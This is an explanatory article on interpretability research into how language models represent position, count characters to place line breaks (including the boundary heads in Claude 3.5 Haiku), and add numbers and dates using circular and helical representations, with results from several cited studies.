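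The frequencies account for only part of the improvement. In the smallest model, average accuracy was 50.65% with the standard scheme and 51.23% with the full method. It was 50.90% when all heads shared one learned set of frequencies, and 50.77% when each head had its own frequencies but no sharpness factor.

Giving each head its own frequencies may matter more when engineers extend a trained model to longer texts, which they often do by slowing its rotations. Slower rotation helps a head that searches for content, but it can make a previous-token head attend to the wrong token. In the worked example, the head learned a relative phase of one radian for a pair that turns by one radian per token. If that pair turned by half a radian per token, the same phase would make attention peak two tokens back instead of one. Wang and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by training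 only the frequencies and sharpness factors, on 100 samples. At 64,000 tokens, the extended model scored 51.9 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 12.8 for YaRN, a common method that makes the same adjustment in every head.

### Do rotary models also store position in the residual stream?

Rotary embedding adds no positional curve to the residual stream. Later layers could build one, but only if the tokens differ. If every token were the same, every head would average identical vectors, and the residual stream would be the same at all positions no matter how the heads divided their attention. A special token at the start of the text provides the needed difference, and heads can use their attention to it to recover absolute position, as some early heads in GPT-2 do.

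*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) tests whether attention scores in rotary language models depend on absolute position. It fits each head's scores with a separate value for every distance between query and key, then measures how much more of the variance the absolute positions explain. In Llama-3.2-3B, they explained a further 30% of the variance for queries among the first five tokens, 3% for queries at positions 12 to 24, and less than 2% after that. Rotary models therefore have access to absolute position, but mostly at the beginning of a text.

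Removing the causal mask reduced the average gain to between 9% and 35% of its original size in the three models tested. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappeared to softmax, which divides attention among more tokens at later positions, and the part that remained to positional content in the residual stream. This split is uncertain because they describe measuring scores before softmax, so dividing attention among more tokens could affect those scores only through the outputs of earlier layers.

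In Llama-3.2-1B, they also deleted the direction in the residual stream that best predicts position. The gain fell by only 3%, compared with 17% when they disabled 52 random heads. This rules out a code that relies on a single direction, but not one that uses a curve through several dimensions, since deleting one direction would leave most of the curve intact.

Models that read text in both directions have no causal mask to provide information about position. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports that probes for absolute position explained between 6% and 32% of the variance in such a model with rotary embeddings, depending on the layer. With added positional vectors, they explained up to 99%.

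The clearest evidence that rotary models can build positional structure comes from vision models. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared models that add a learned position vector to each image tile with models that rotate queries and keys by the tile's row and column. They shuffled the contents of the tiles so that any remaining spatial pattern had to come from position. In the rotary models, this pattern was absent at the input and grew over the first few layers, as nearby tiles came to have similar vectors. Switching off the row rotations removed information about rows but left most of the information about columns.

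Rotations specify only the offsets between tiles, so the models need a reference point for absolute position, and they seem to use the edge of the image. After four layers, probes identified the row or column of tiles at the border with 95% to 100% accuracy, but their accuracy was only 14% to 56% in the interior, where guessing would give 7%. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six layers and restored them in the last six. By the final layer, the models had recovered 50% to 71% of the spatial pattern.

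None of these studies found a helix of token positions like GPT-2's in a rotary language model. Rotary models can have curves in their residual streams, such as the circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B. But they have little need for a curve to work out the distance between two tokens, because the rotation already supplies that distance to every attention head.

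## Rotating, comparing and building curves: how a model decides to break a line

Rotary embedding gives every attention head the distance between two tokens, but some tasks depend on distances in other units. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width in characters, and a model that predicts such text has to detect when the next word won't fit. Tokens differ in length and the input doesn't include their character counts, so the model has to compute its position in the line. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from the first layer to the prediction of the line break.

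Researchers took prose without line breaks and wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to the correct line breaks at every width. It has to infer the width, because each earlier break shows only that the last word on the line fit and the next word did not.

In the main example, each line holds up to 50 characters. The current line is 42 characters long after "called", and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model breaks the line, although a shorter word such as "tin" would have fit.

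### Several heads build one curve

The count starts from the lengths of individual tokens, which the embedding contains. The directions for token lengths from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle, with a third component that oscillates. Attention heads then add up these lengths. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis because the heads' outputs affect the count about four times as much.

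A single attention head could count characters by giving 2% of its attention to each token since the last line break and the rest to the line break itself. It would copy nothing from the line break, and from each token it would copy a vector in a fixed direction, with magnitude proportional to the number of characters in the token. The magnitude of its output would then be proportional to the total number of characters. This works for up to 50 tokens, but the counts lie along a straight ray, which is a poor way to represent 150 values. Either the largest vectors are enormous or neighbouring counts are too close together to distinguish. Normalization makes this worse because it discards most differences in magnitude.

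The trained heads in layer 0 (the first layer) also attend to the line break by default, but each one stops doing so at a different point. Head 1 attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. While it attends only to the line break, its output is evidence for character counts from 5 to 20 and against counts from 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, about eight tokens must have passed, so its output favours a count near 40. It then corrects for token length, shifting the estimate down if the tokens it attends to are shorter than four characters and up if they have five or more. While its attention is split between the line break and other tokens, its output mixes the two estimates.

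This also shows why one head can't supply the curvature. A head's output is a weighted average of the vectors it copies. If it copies N from the line break and T from a typical token, and gives a share A of its attention to tokens, the output is

(1 − A)N + AT.

As A rises from 0 to 1, the output moves along the straight segment from N to T. Differences between short and long tokens add a little width to this path, but the average output is nearly one-dimensional.

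Two such heads can make a path that turns. Suppose the first head's output grows from zero to a vector u over the first 40 characters of a line, and the second head's output grows from zero to a perpendicular vector v over the next 40. Their sum is u/2 after 20 characters, u after 40, u + v/2 after 60 and u + v after 80. The path makes a right-angle turn after 40 characters, though each head's output follows a straight line. If the heads' ranges overlap, the corner becomes a smooth curve.

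In Claude 3.5 Haiku, five heads in layer 0 do most of the counting. Gurnee and colleagues estimated the true count from the sum of these heads' outputs with an R² of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 when they used 11 heads from the first two layers. The heads in layer 1 combine token lengths with the rough count from layer 0, and their individual outputs are curved because their input is already curved.

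The count is still somewhat imprecise after layer 1. Probes trained there to pick one of 150 possible counts are typically off by five characters, about the length of a word. Over the next layers, the vectors for nearby counts on the curve become easier to tell apart.

The model also needs the line width, which it represents at each line-break token as the number of characters since the previous break. A partly different set of heads computes this, probably because a head that attends to the last line break by default has to work differently when the current token is itself a line break. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width or give more weight to recent ones.

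### Why the curve ripples

The count curve represents 150 values but lies mostly in six dimensions. This produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The vector for each count is similar to those for nearby counts, points partly away from those for counts further off, and is slightly similar again to those for counts further still. The curve therefore ripples instead of following a plain arc.

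They explain the ringing with an idealized circle of values. Ideally, each value's vector would be similar to its close neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with one dimension per value. The similarity between two vectors is then a narrow peak as a function of the distance between their values, and a narrow peak is a sum of cosines of many frequencies. With only a few dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the strongest few cosines. These can't cancel everywhere outside the peak, so they leave waves on both sides of it.

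Suppose 150 values lie around a circle and their representation has five equally strong dimensions: one constant, two for frequency 1 and two for frequency 2. The similarity between two values whose angles differ by x is (1 + 2 cos x + 2 cos 2x)/5. The table compares this with cos x, the similarity on a plain circle.

| Values apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain circle, two dimensions | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
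| Two frequencies, five dimensions | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The second frequency makes the peak narrower and adds a ring of positive similarity on the far side of the circle. It also makes the curve about 1.4 times as long as a plain circle of the same radius, so neighbouring values are further apart. Adding a third frequency and two more dimensions makes the curve twice as long as the plain circle. Ripples therefore let a model fit more distinguishable values into a few dimensions without making any vector longer.

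The same pattern appears without any cosines in the design. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts the six nearest on each side in the sequence and repels the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve. Some similarity between distant points is unavoidable. Among unit vectors in six dimensions, the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs, including each vector with itself, is at least 1/6, or about 0.17. If every point were parallel to its 12 neighbours and perpendicular to everything else, the average would be only 0.13.

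Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive ripples from the training text instead. They show that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mostly on the time between them. They prove that when word statistics have this symmetry, each principal component of the words' embeddings is a wave. Slow waves produce the overall loop or arc, and faster, weaker waves produce the ripples. The linebreak study is one of their motivating cases, but their proof is about words. No word means "42 characters into the line", so the theory can't directly explain a curve that the model has to recompute at every token. Limited dimensions are the more likely cause there, though both explanations predict a curve made of a few slow waves.

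Another advantage of waves is that a linear map can slide the whole curve along itself, as with the fixed positional waves of the first transformers. Most rippled curves, including those from the simulation, don't allow this, but the count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close. Waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the directions that explain the most variance. The gap arises partly because the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones.

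### Comparing the count with the width

The model now has the number of characters so far in the line, stored at the current token, and the line width, stored at the previous line break. An attention head can compare the two when it computes the attention score from the current token to that line break.

As with token positions, a straight-line code would not be enough. Apart from terms that depend on only one of the two quantities, the attention score could only be a multiple of the character count times the line width. With 42 characters on a line of width 50, that product is 2,100. On a line of width 100, it is 4,200, although the limit is much further away. If the two quantities are represented as curves in two or more dimensions, the query-key matrix can rotate one curve onto the other, so that the score peaks at a fixed difference between line width and character count.

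Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the character count with the line width, and call them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is still only about 0.25. After one boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions, the highest similarity is nearly 1, and it occurs between a count and a slightly larger width. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the two sets of directions show almost no relation. The boundary head therefore aligns two curves that were mostly in separate subspaces and shifts one of them by a few characters, which is more than rotating a curve within its own plane.

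As a result, the head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. Ringing gives some other combinations of count and width moderately high attention scores, but softmax reduces their effect. The same comparison works for text that separates its lines with double line breaks or vertical bars, because where the head attends doesn't depend on what it copies.

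One boundary head can't measure the remaining space precisely. Its response rises to a peak and falls again, so two different distances can produce the same response. The first boundary head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model resolves this with further heads in the same layer, each with a different offset:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
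|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output is again almost a straight line, and the three outputs add up to a curve, this time in two dimensions. They account for 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. Two dimensions are enough because the model needs the number of characters remaining only near the end of a line, so the curve has to distinguish far fewer values than the count curve. Similar groups of about three heads occur in several layers.

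### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads estimate the space left without regard to the next word. Near the end, the model combines that estimate with a prediction of the next word's length. To see how, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and both are only mildly curved.

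If we simplify the curves for the characters remaining (i) and the length of the next token (j) to straight lines, the activation contains iu + jv, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Its dot product with v − u is j − i, which is positive exactly when the token is too long to fit. A flat boundary therefore separates the cases where the model should break the line from those where it shouldn't, and a neuron can apply that boundary with a single weighted sum. (The paper gives the condition for a break as i − j ≥ 0, but that is the condition for the token to fit.) If both numbers lay along the same direction u, the activation would contain only their sum, so the model couldn't distinguish eight characters left and a ten-character token from ten characters left and an eight-character token.

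On real text, the flat boundary has an AUC of 0.91, meaning that if we pick at random one position where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions. Others come from the model's uncertainty about the next word, since the averages were based on the word that actually followed.

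The model seems to check only the word it considers most likely. A more thorough method would move the probability of every word that doesn't fit to the line break. If the model did this, the words that do fit should keep their relative probabilities when the line breaks are removed from the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two distributions and found them quite different. They also say that the flat boundary can't be the whole mechanism, because many words span several tokens and the model must somehow allow for the whole word's length.

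### Substituted counts and visual illusions

Overwriting the character count changes whether the model predicts a line break. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. They did this in three neighbouring early layers for the last two tokens, keeping the earlier token's count six below the later one's so the two stayed consistent. They also found that removing the two dimensions that represent characters remaining had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, and that substituting other values in those dimensions changed the model's prediction.

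These are strong tests of whether the model uses count and width. They are weaker evidence for the rotation, because they change those two quantities but not the heads' matrices. The case for rotation depends on how precisely the matrices align count with width. A more direct test would change a boundary head's offset and check whether the model broke lines earlier or later.

Understanding the mechanism also let Gurnee and colleagues predict how to mislead the model. In git diffs, which list changes to code, some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to the string "@@", where a count might sensibly restart. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, these heads attended partly to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which added arrowheads make a line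 look longer or shorter.

To test how specific the effect was, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break remained the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to be more disruptive. This supports the account, but code symbols could also lower the probability without any miscounting, by making the model predict code, where prose-style wrapping is less likely. A further experiment, in which the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, helps to rule this out. Inserting "@@" changed the model's answer, regardless of the order of the options. If the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative,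 the model chose the alternative, as expected if the count restarts at "@@".

### What carries over to open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models they can inspect. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the first part of the study on several model families, with every text wrapped at 150 characters.

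| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Layer where a linear probe works best | R² of that probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range over four sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The curve itself replicated well in the stronger models, where the average vectors for successive counts form a smooth path that makes roughly one steady turn over the 150 characters. GPT-2 has only a faint version, even though its largest size has several times as many parameters as Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to how much wrapped text was in each model's training data.

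Two details differed from the results in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three dimensions held nearly all the variance, rather than six, and the count was never easiest to decode in the first two layers. Using a single line width may partly explain these differences. If every line has 150 characters, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the number so far, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In its later layers, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the characters remaining, so a late peak in decodability in an open model could reflect that quantity. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width.

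The two Pythia models also show that a decodable count doesn't guarantee correct line breaks. A probe recovers the count slightly better from the smaller model, but that model correctly predicts barely more than half as many line breaks as the larger one. The smaller model probably falls short in a step after counting, perhaps in comparing the count with the line width.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added causal tests in Llama-3.1-8B. They too found a helix for the character count, clearest in layer 5, where three dimensions held 96.8% of the variance. Removing those dimensions made the model break lines much further from the right place, while removing three random dimensions had little effect.

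Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the model's line breaks by improving the helix. On widths of up to 300 characters, the model's breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. They trained a small set of additional weights to bring the layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without training on the correct line breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for additional weights trained directly on the line breaks. The ideal helix also explained 93% of the variance, up from 69%.

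A second experiment suggests that the cleaner count explains little of the improvement in line breaks. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activations, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. Training towards the helix must therefore have changed something else that matters more. One candidate is the estimate of the line width, because a model that has seen few lines has little evidence about the width, however well it counts. The original model was worst when it had seen only one to three lines, with an average error of 32.9 characters, and training on line breaks reduced this to 6.8.

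Neither study tested whether open models have boundary heads, but *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) gives a hint of something similar. It examines requests such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope", where the model has to compare its progress with a target length, as it does with a line. The model almost always gets the length exactly right for targets below 11 words. The paper identifies "countdown" heads for this task, and Todd and colleagues describe the circuitry as similar to that for line breaks.

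Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for transformed curves in four other ordered quantities: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position of a cell in a table and the order of magnitude of a number. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each attention head, they calculated a twist score, which is one minus the correlation between two sets of distances. The first set is the distances between the average residual stream vectors for different values of a quantity. The second is the distances between the same vectors after the head's query matrix is applied. The table gives the highest score for any head in each model.

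| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Indentation | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Order of magnitude | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

A head can score high without keeping the values in order. In Qwen3-4B, the high-scoring heads for indentation kept the levels roughly in order along their main direction, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, but the correlation was 0.23 or less for the high-scoring heads for order of magnitude.

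Bassi and Tomar interpret the low scores for brackets as a sign that the embedding already arranges the depths, so the heads have nothing to construct. This is doubtful, because the depth at a bracket depends on all the brackets before it. Their probes for depth were nearly perfect on the training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on new data. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical and only depth 0 was clearly different, so the model may mostly distinguish text inside brackets from text outside them.

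The open models differ more clearly from Claude 3.5 Haiku in how they represent table columns. In all three open models, more than 90% of the variance among columns lay along one direction, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found rippled curves for both rows and columns in Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, the tables given to the open models had at most nine columns, and representing a short range requires less curvature.

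Bassi and Tomar also replaced the activations along the three main directions for each quantity with those from a token with a different value. For indentation, this lowered probe accuracy by between 49 and 67 percentage points, while doing the same along random directions made almost no difference. The experiment shows where the information is but not that the models use it, because they measured only the probes and not the models' predictions.

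The twist score is also a poor test for boundary heads. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a head that rotated a curve perfectly would score zero. High scores indicate that a head stretches, flattens or scrambles the curve. The score uses only the queries, while a boundary head's offset appears only when its queries are compared with its keys. And most of these quantities have no counterpart to the line width, so a head would have no second curve to match. The results are therefore not evidence for or against boundary heads in open models. A proper test would vary the line width and measure, for each head, which count's query best matches each width's key.

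## How language models add numbers and dates

Language models learn from all kinds of text, unlike the networks that learned the clock and pizza algorithms, which only did arithmetic. Language models also place some quantities on circles, and can often add them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported circles that represent the days of the week and the months of the year, the first circles known to affect a language model's answers.

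### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found the circles with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They grouped similar directions and examined the shape each group produces. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group places the days of the week in order around a circle, and another does the same for the months.

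One test of whether models use such circles has 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having them is not enough to do the sums.

In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the weekday or month token to a circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that no other copy of the day remained in that activation. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than copying the five strongest principal components from another prompt. On Mistral 7B, they also tried points from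 the centre out to twice the normal radius, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

Attention heads copy the starting day to the final token in layers 15 to 17, and MLPs then compute the answer there. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, subtracting everything that depends only on the starting day or only on the number of days to add leaves a clean circle for the answer. The model therefore has one circle before the computation and another after it, as in the clock algorithm.

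The gaps between the seven weekdays on the circle probably don't mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day moves its point towards the previous day, and "very late" moves it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at a train's departure time by about a minute at most, whereas an equally large move out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days does not fill the gaps either, because it mostly moves the point from one day straight towards the centre.

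These results concern the weekday names themselves. Mistral 7B does represent the word "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, but modular addition doesn't need the positions between days, since adding a whole number of days always lands on one of the seven points.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar structure in ordinary sums. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

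GPT-J's activations for the numbers contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and their strongest principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a helix with one straight direction and four circles:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]ᵀ

Each period T is the number of steps in one full turn, and the matrix C maps the nine terms into the residual stream. Only eight terms contribute, since the sine term for T = 2 is zero for every whole number. They included T = 100 because that wave is large and 100 is a natural period in base ten. To fit C, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, ran a linear regression and mapped the result back to the full residual stream.

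To test the fit, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to a + b. The table shows the average rise in GPT-J over 100 pairs of sums, at the layer where each replacement worked best.

| Replacement for the activation | Rise in the logit of a + b |
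|---|---|
| The full activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the straight direction | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix restores more of the answer than nine principal components do, even though they capture more of the variance. It therefore seems to isolate the variation that matters for addition. Nearly all of its effect comes from the circles. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, it had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit just any data. The helix does less well on some other tasks. When GPT-J multiplies by 1.5, the rise is 5.16 with the helix and 6.65 with principal components, so the model's representation of numbers must contain more than the helix.

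Adding along the straight direction alone would be simpler but requires great precision. A line fits the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.5 per number. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added points along this line, they got less than 20% of the sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

Circles with short periods supply the missing precision. For example, to add 27 and 58 on a circle with a period of 10, each step is 36°, so 27 is at 252° and 58 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, each step is 3.6°, and the sum is at 306°, the position of 85. If all four circles have equal weight and use the clock's readout, 85 scores 4, while 84 and 86 each score 1.12.

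The next highest are 75 and 95, at 3.81 each, because they differ from 85 only on the circle with a period of 100. Most of the wrong numbers GPT-J gives are likewise off by ten, with 46% ten too low and 28% ten too high. Failing to carry could also make an answer ten too low, but such errors are no more common in sums that require carrying. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the readout.

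### From two helices to a third

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the computation in most detail in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 448 attention heads. Patching 20 of the heads has 84% of the effect of patching all 448. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last token. Five later heads pass the helix of a + b to the logits, and the other four do some of both.

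MLPs do most of the computation. At the last token, the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble a helix for a + b. MLPs 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b restores more of the answer than 27 principal components do.

The researchers then examined the 4,587 neurons that matter most for addition, about 1% of the total. GPT-J still completes 80% of the prompts when all other neurons are held at their average values. The researchers described each neuron's pre-activation with a formula containing straight-line terms and waves in a, b and a + b, with the helix's four periods. Replacing the real pre-activations with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance. The formulas rely mainly on the waves in a and b in MLPs 14 to 18, and on the waves in a + b in later layers.

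This shows the inputs and outputs of the middle layers, but not how those layers compute one from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-sum identity, but they could not isolate that computation and say they do not know the exact mechanism. Their evidence for calling the algorithm the "clock" is therefore its inputs and outputs, which are the same in the pizza algorithm.

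Their evidence does not rule out a pizza-like step, in which pairs with the same sum can land at different distances from the centre. A curve fitted to a + b alone averages over those distances, and on a single circle it would still capture about 80% of the variance. The patching test also misses this variation. It uses the same point for every pair with the same sum, so it would restore the right answer even if the model's own points varied in distance.

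A better test would compare 20 + 25 with 22 + 23. On the circle with a period of 10, 20 and 25 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre, while the average of 22 and 23 is 0.95 of the radius away from it. If GPT-J adds the two copied points before folding them, its answer circle should be much weaker for 20 + 25 than for 22 + 23. If it uses a clock instead, the circle should be equally strong for both.

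The evidence suggests that GPT-J is not a clock in Zhong and colleagues' sense, in which attention does the multiplication. Only the four mixed heads could help form the new helix, and treating all 20 heads as simple carriers still preserves about 70% of the effect. GPT-J's MLP neurons are not gated, so any products they compute must come from their nonlinear activation function, as in the small ReLU networks.

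Llama-3.1-8B may work differently. The helix for a + b has a weaker effect in this model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model's gated neurons allow other algorithms.

### Waves, digit lookup and heuristics

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found similar waves, which they call Fourier features, in GPT-2 XL after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. Slow waves give the answer's approximate size, while fast waves, with periods of about ten or less, determine properties such as its last digit. To separate these two roles, they removed slow or fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The intact model's accuracy was 99.7%, and the table shows the accuracy after each removal.

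| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division. Without slow waves in the MLPs, answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than six.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention performs most of the modular addition, which seems to conflict with the findings in GPT-J. The two studies used different models and different tests. Removing waves from a head's output shows that the answer depends on those waves, but not that the head computed them. In GPT-J, late heads pass on a sum that MLPs have already computed, and removing fast waves from those heads would also cause errors in the last digit.

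The waves come largely from pretraining. GPT-2 small reached 54% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it on addition from scratch, but 100% when they gave it a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds such waves across language models, but reports that models trained on addition from scratch develop them only when numbers are split into tokens in certain ways. If each number is a single token, a model can add in several ways, and the representation it learns depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates its weights.

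Having the waves for a and b also doesn't guarantee that a model forms the wave for their sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra training on arithmetic. Linear probes at the answer position recovered the last digits of a and b, but almost no information about the last digit of a + b.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a "bag of heuristics" instead of in terms of waves. The study covered GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the logits of answers that fit it. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. About 200 neurons per layer are enough to produce correct answers, and the researchers matched 91% of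 the most important ones to such a pattern.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add two numbers. One looks up the last digit of the answer from the last digits of the two numbers, and the other estimates the answer's size. For 27 + 58, the digits 7 and 8 give a final 5, and an estimate of 83 is enough to choose 85 over 75 and 95. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) instead describes separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that store a three-digit number as one token.

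These accounts are more compatible than they sound. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku match the two roles Zhou and colleagues give fast and slow waves. A lookup feature is also a sum of waves. For example, a detector that responds only to numbers ending in 7 is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, and GPT-2 XL has strong waves at four of those periods. Nikankin and colleagues classify as a heuristic a neuron that responds when both numbers are odd, but its pattern also has a period of 2.

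The method researchers use can also affect how they describe a representation. Engels and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with ten features on artificial points from a circle. The features spread out around the circle, and only some were active for each point. A researcher who looked at one feature at a time would see ten detectors for different parts of the circle and could miss the circle.

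Errors in multiples of ten could come from a misread circle with a period of 100, but they could also come from a poor estimate of size or a faulty circuit for the tens digit, so they don't show whether models use waves. *Close enough?* (2026) cites more specific evidence for waves, a finding that models' arithmetic is more accurate when their output representations follow sine waves more closely.

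The accounts disagree about whether the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules, whereas a clock or pizza algorithm needs many neurons whose outputs combine into a point at the right angle. Neurons that each resemble an on-off switch can still add up to a smooth wave, as they did in Swaroop's networks. Researchers can therefore tell the accounts apart by examining the combined output of groups of neurons.

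### Adding months in base ten

Feucht and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B, and also tested whether the model adds dates on their own circles. On a 12-month circle, passing December should be no harder than any other step. The model's accuracy suggests otherwise:

| Task | Answer within the first cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
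| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

Questions that pass the end of the cycle also involve larger numbers, so this evidence is only suggestive. Copying activations between tasks gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces that hold the starting month, the number to add and the answer. At the last token, the month and the number remain separate until the MLP in layer 18 combines them. When they copied the activations in the answer's subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce February.

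The intermediate number distinguishes sums that lead to the same month. Activations from questions whose sums are 9 and 21 make the model output different numbers, although both sums mean September. The model also sometimes output 114 instead of 14. These numbers differ by 100, which is a multiple of every period that Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100), so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle.

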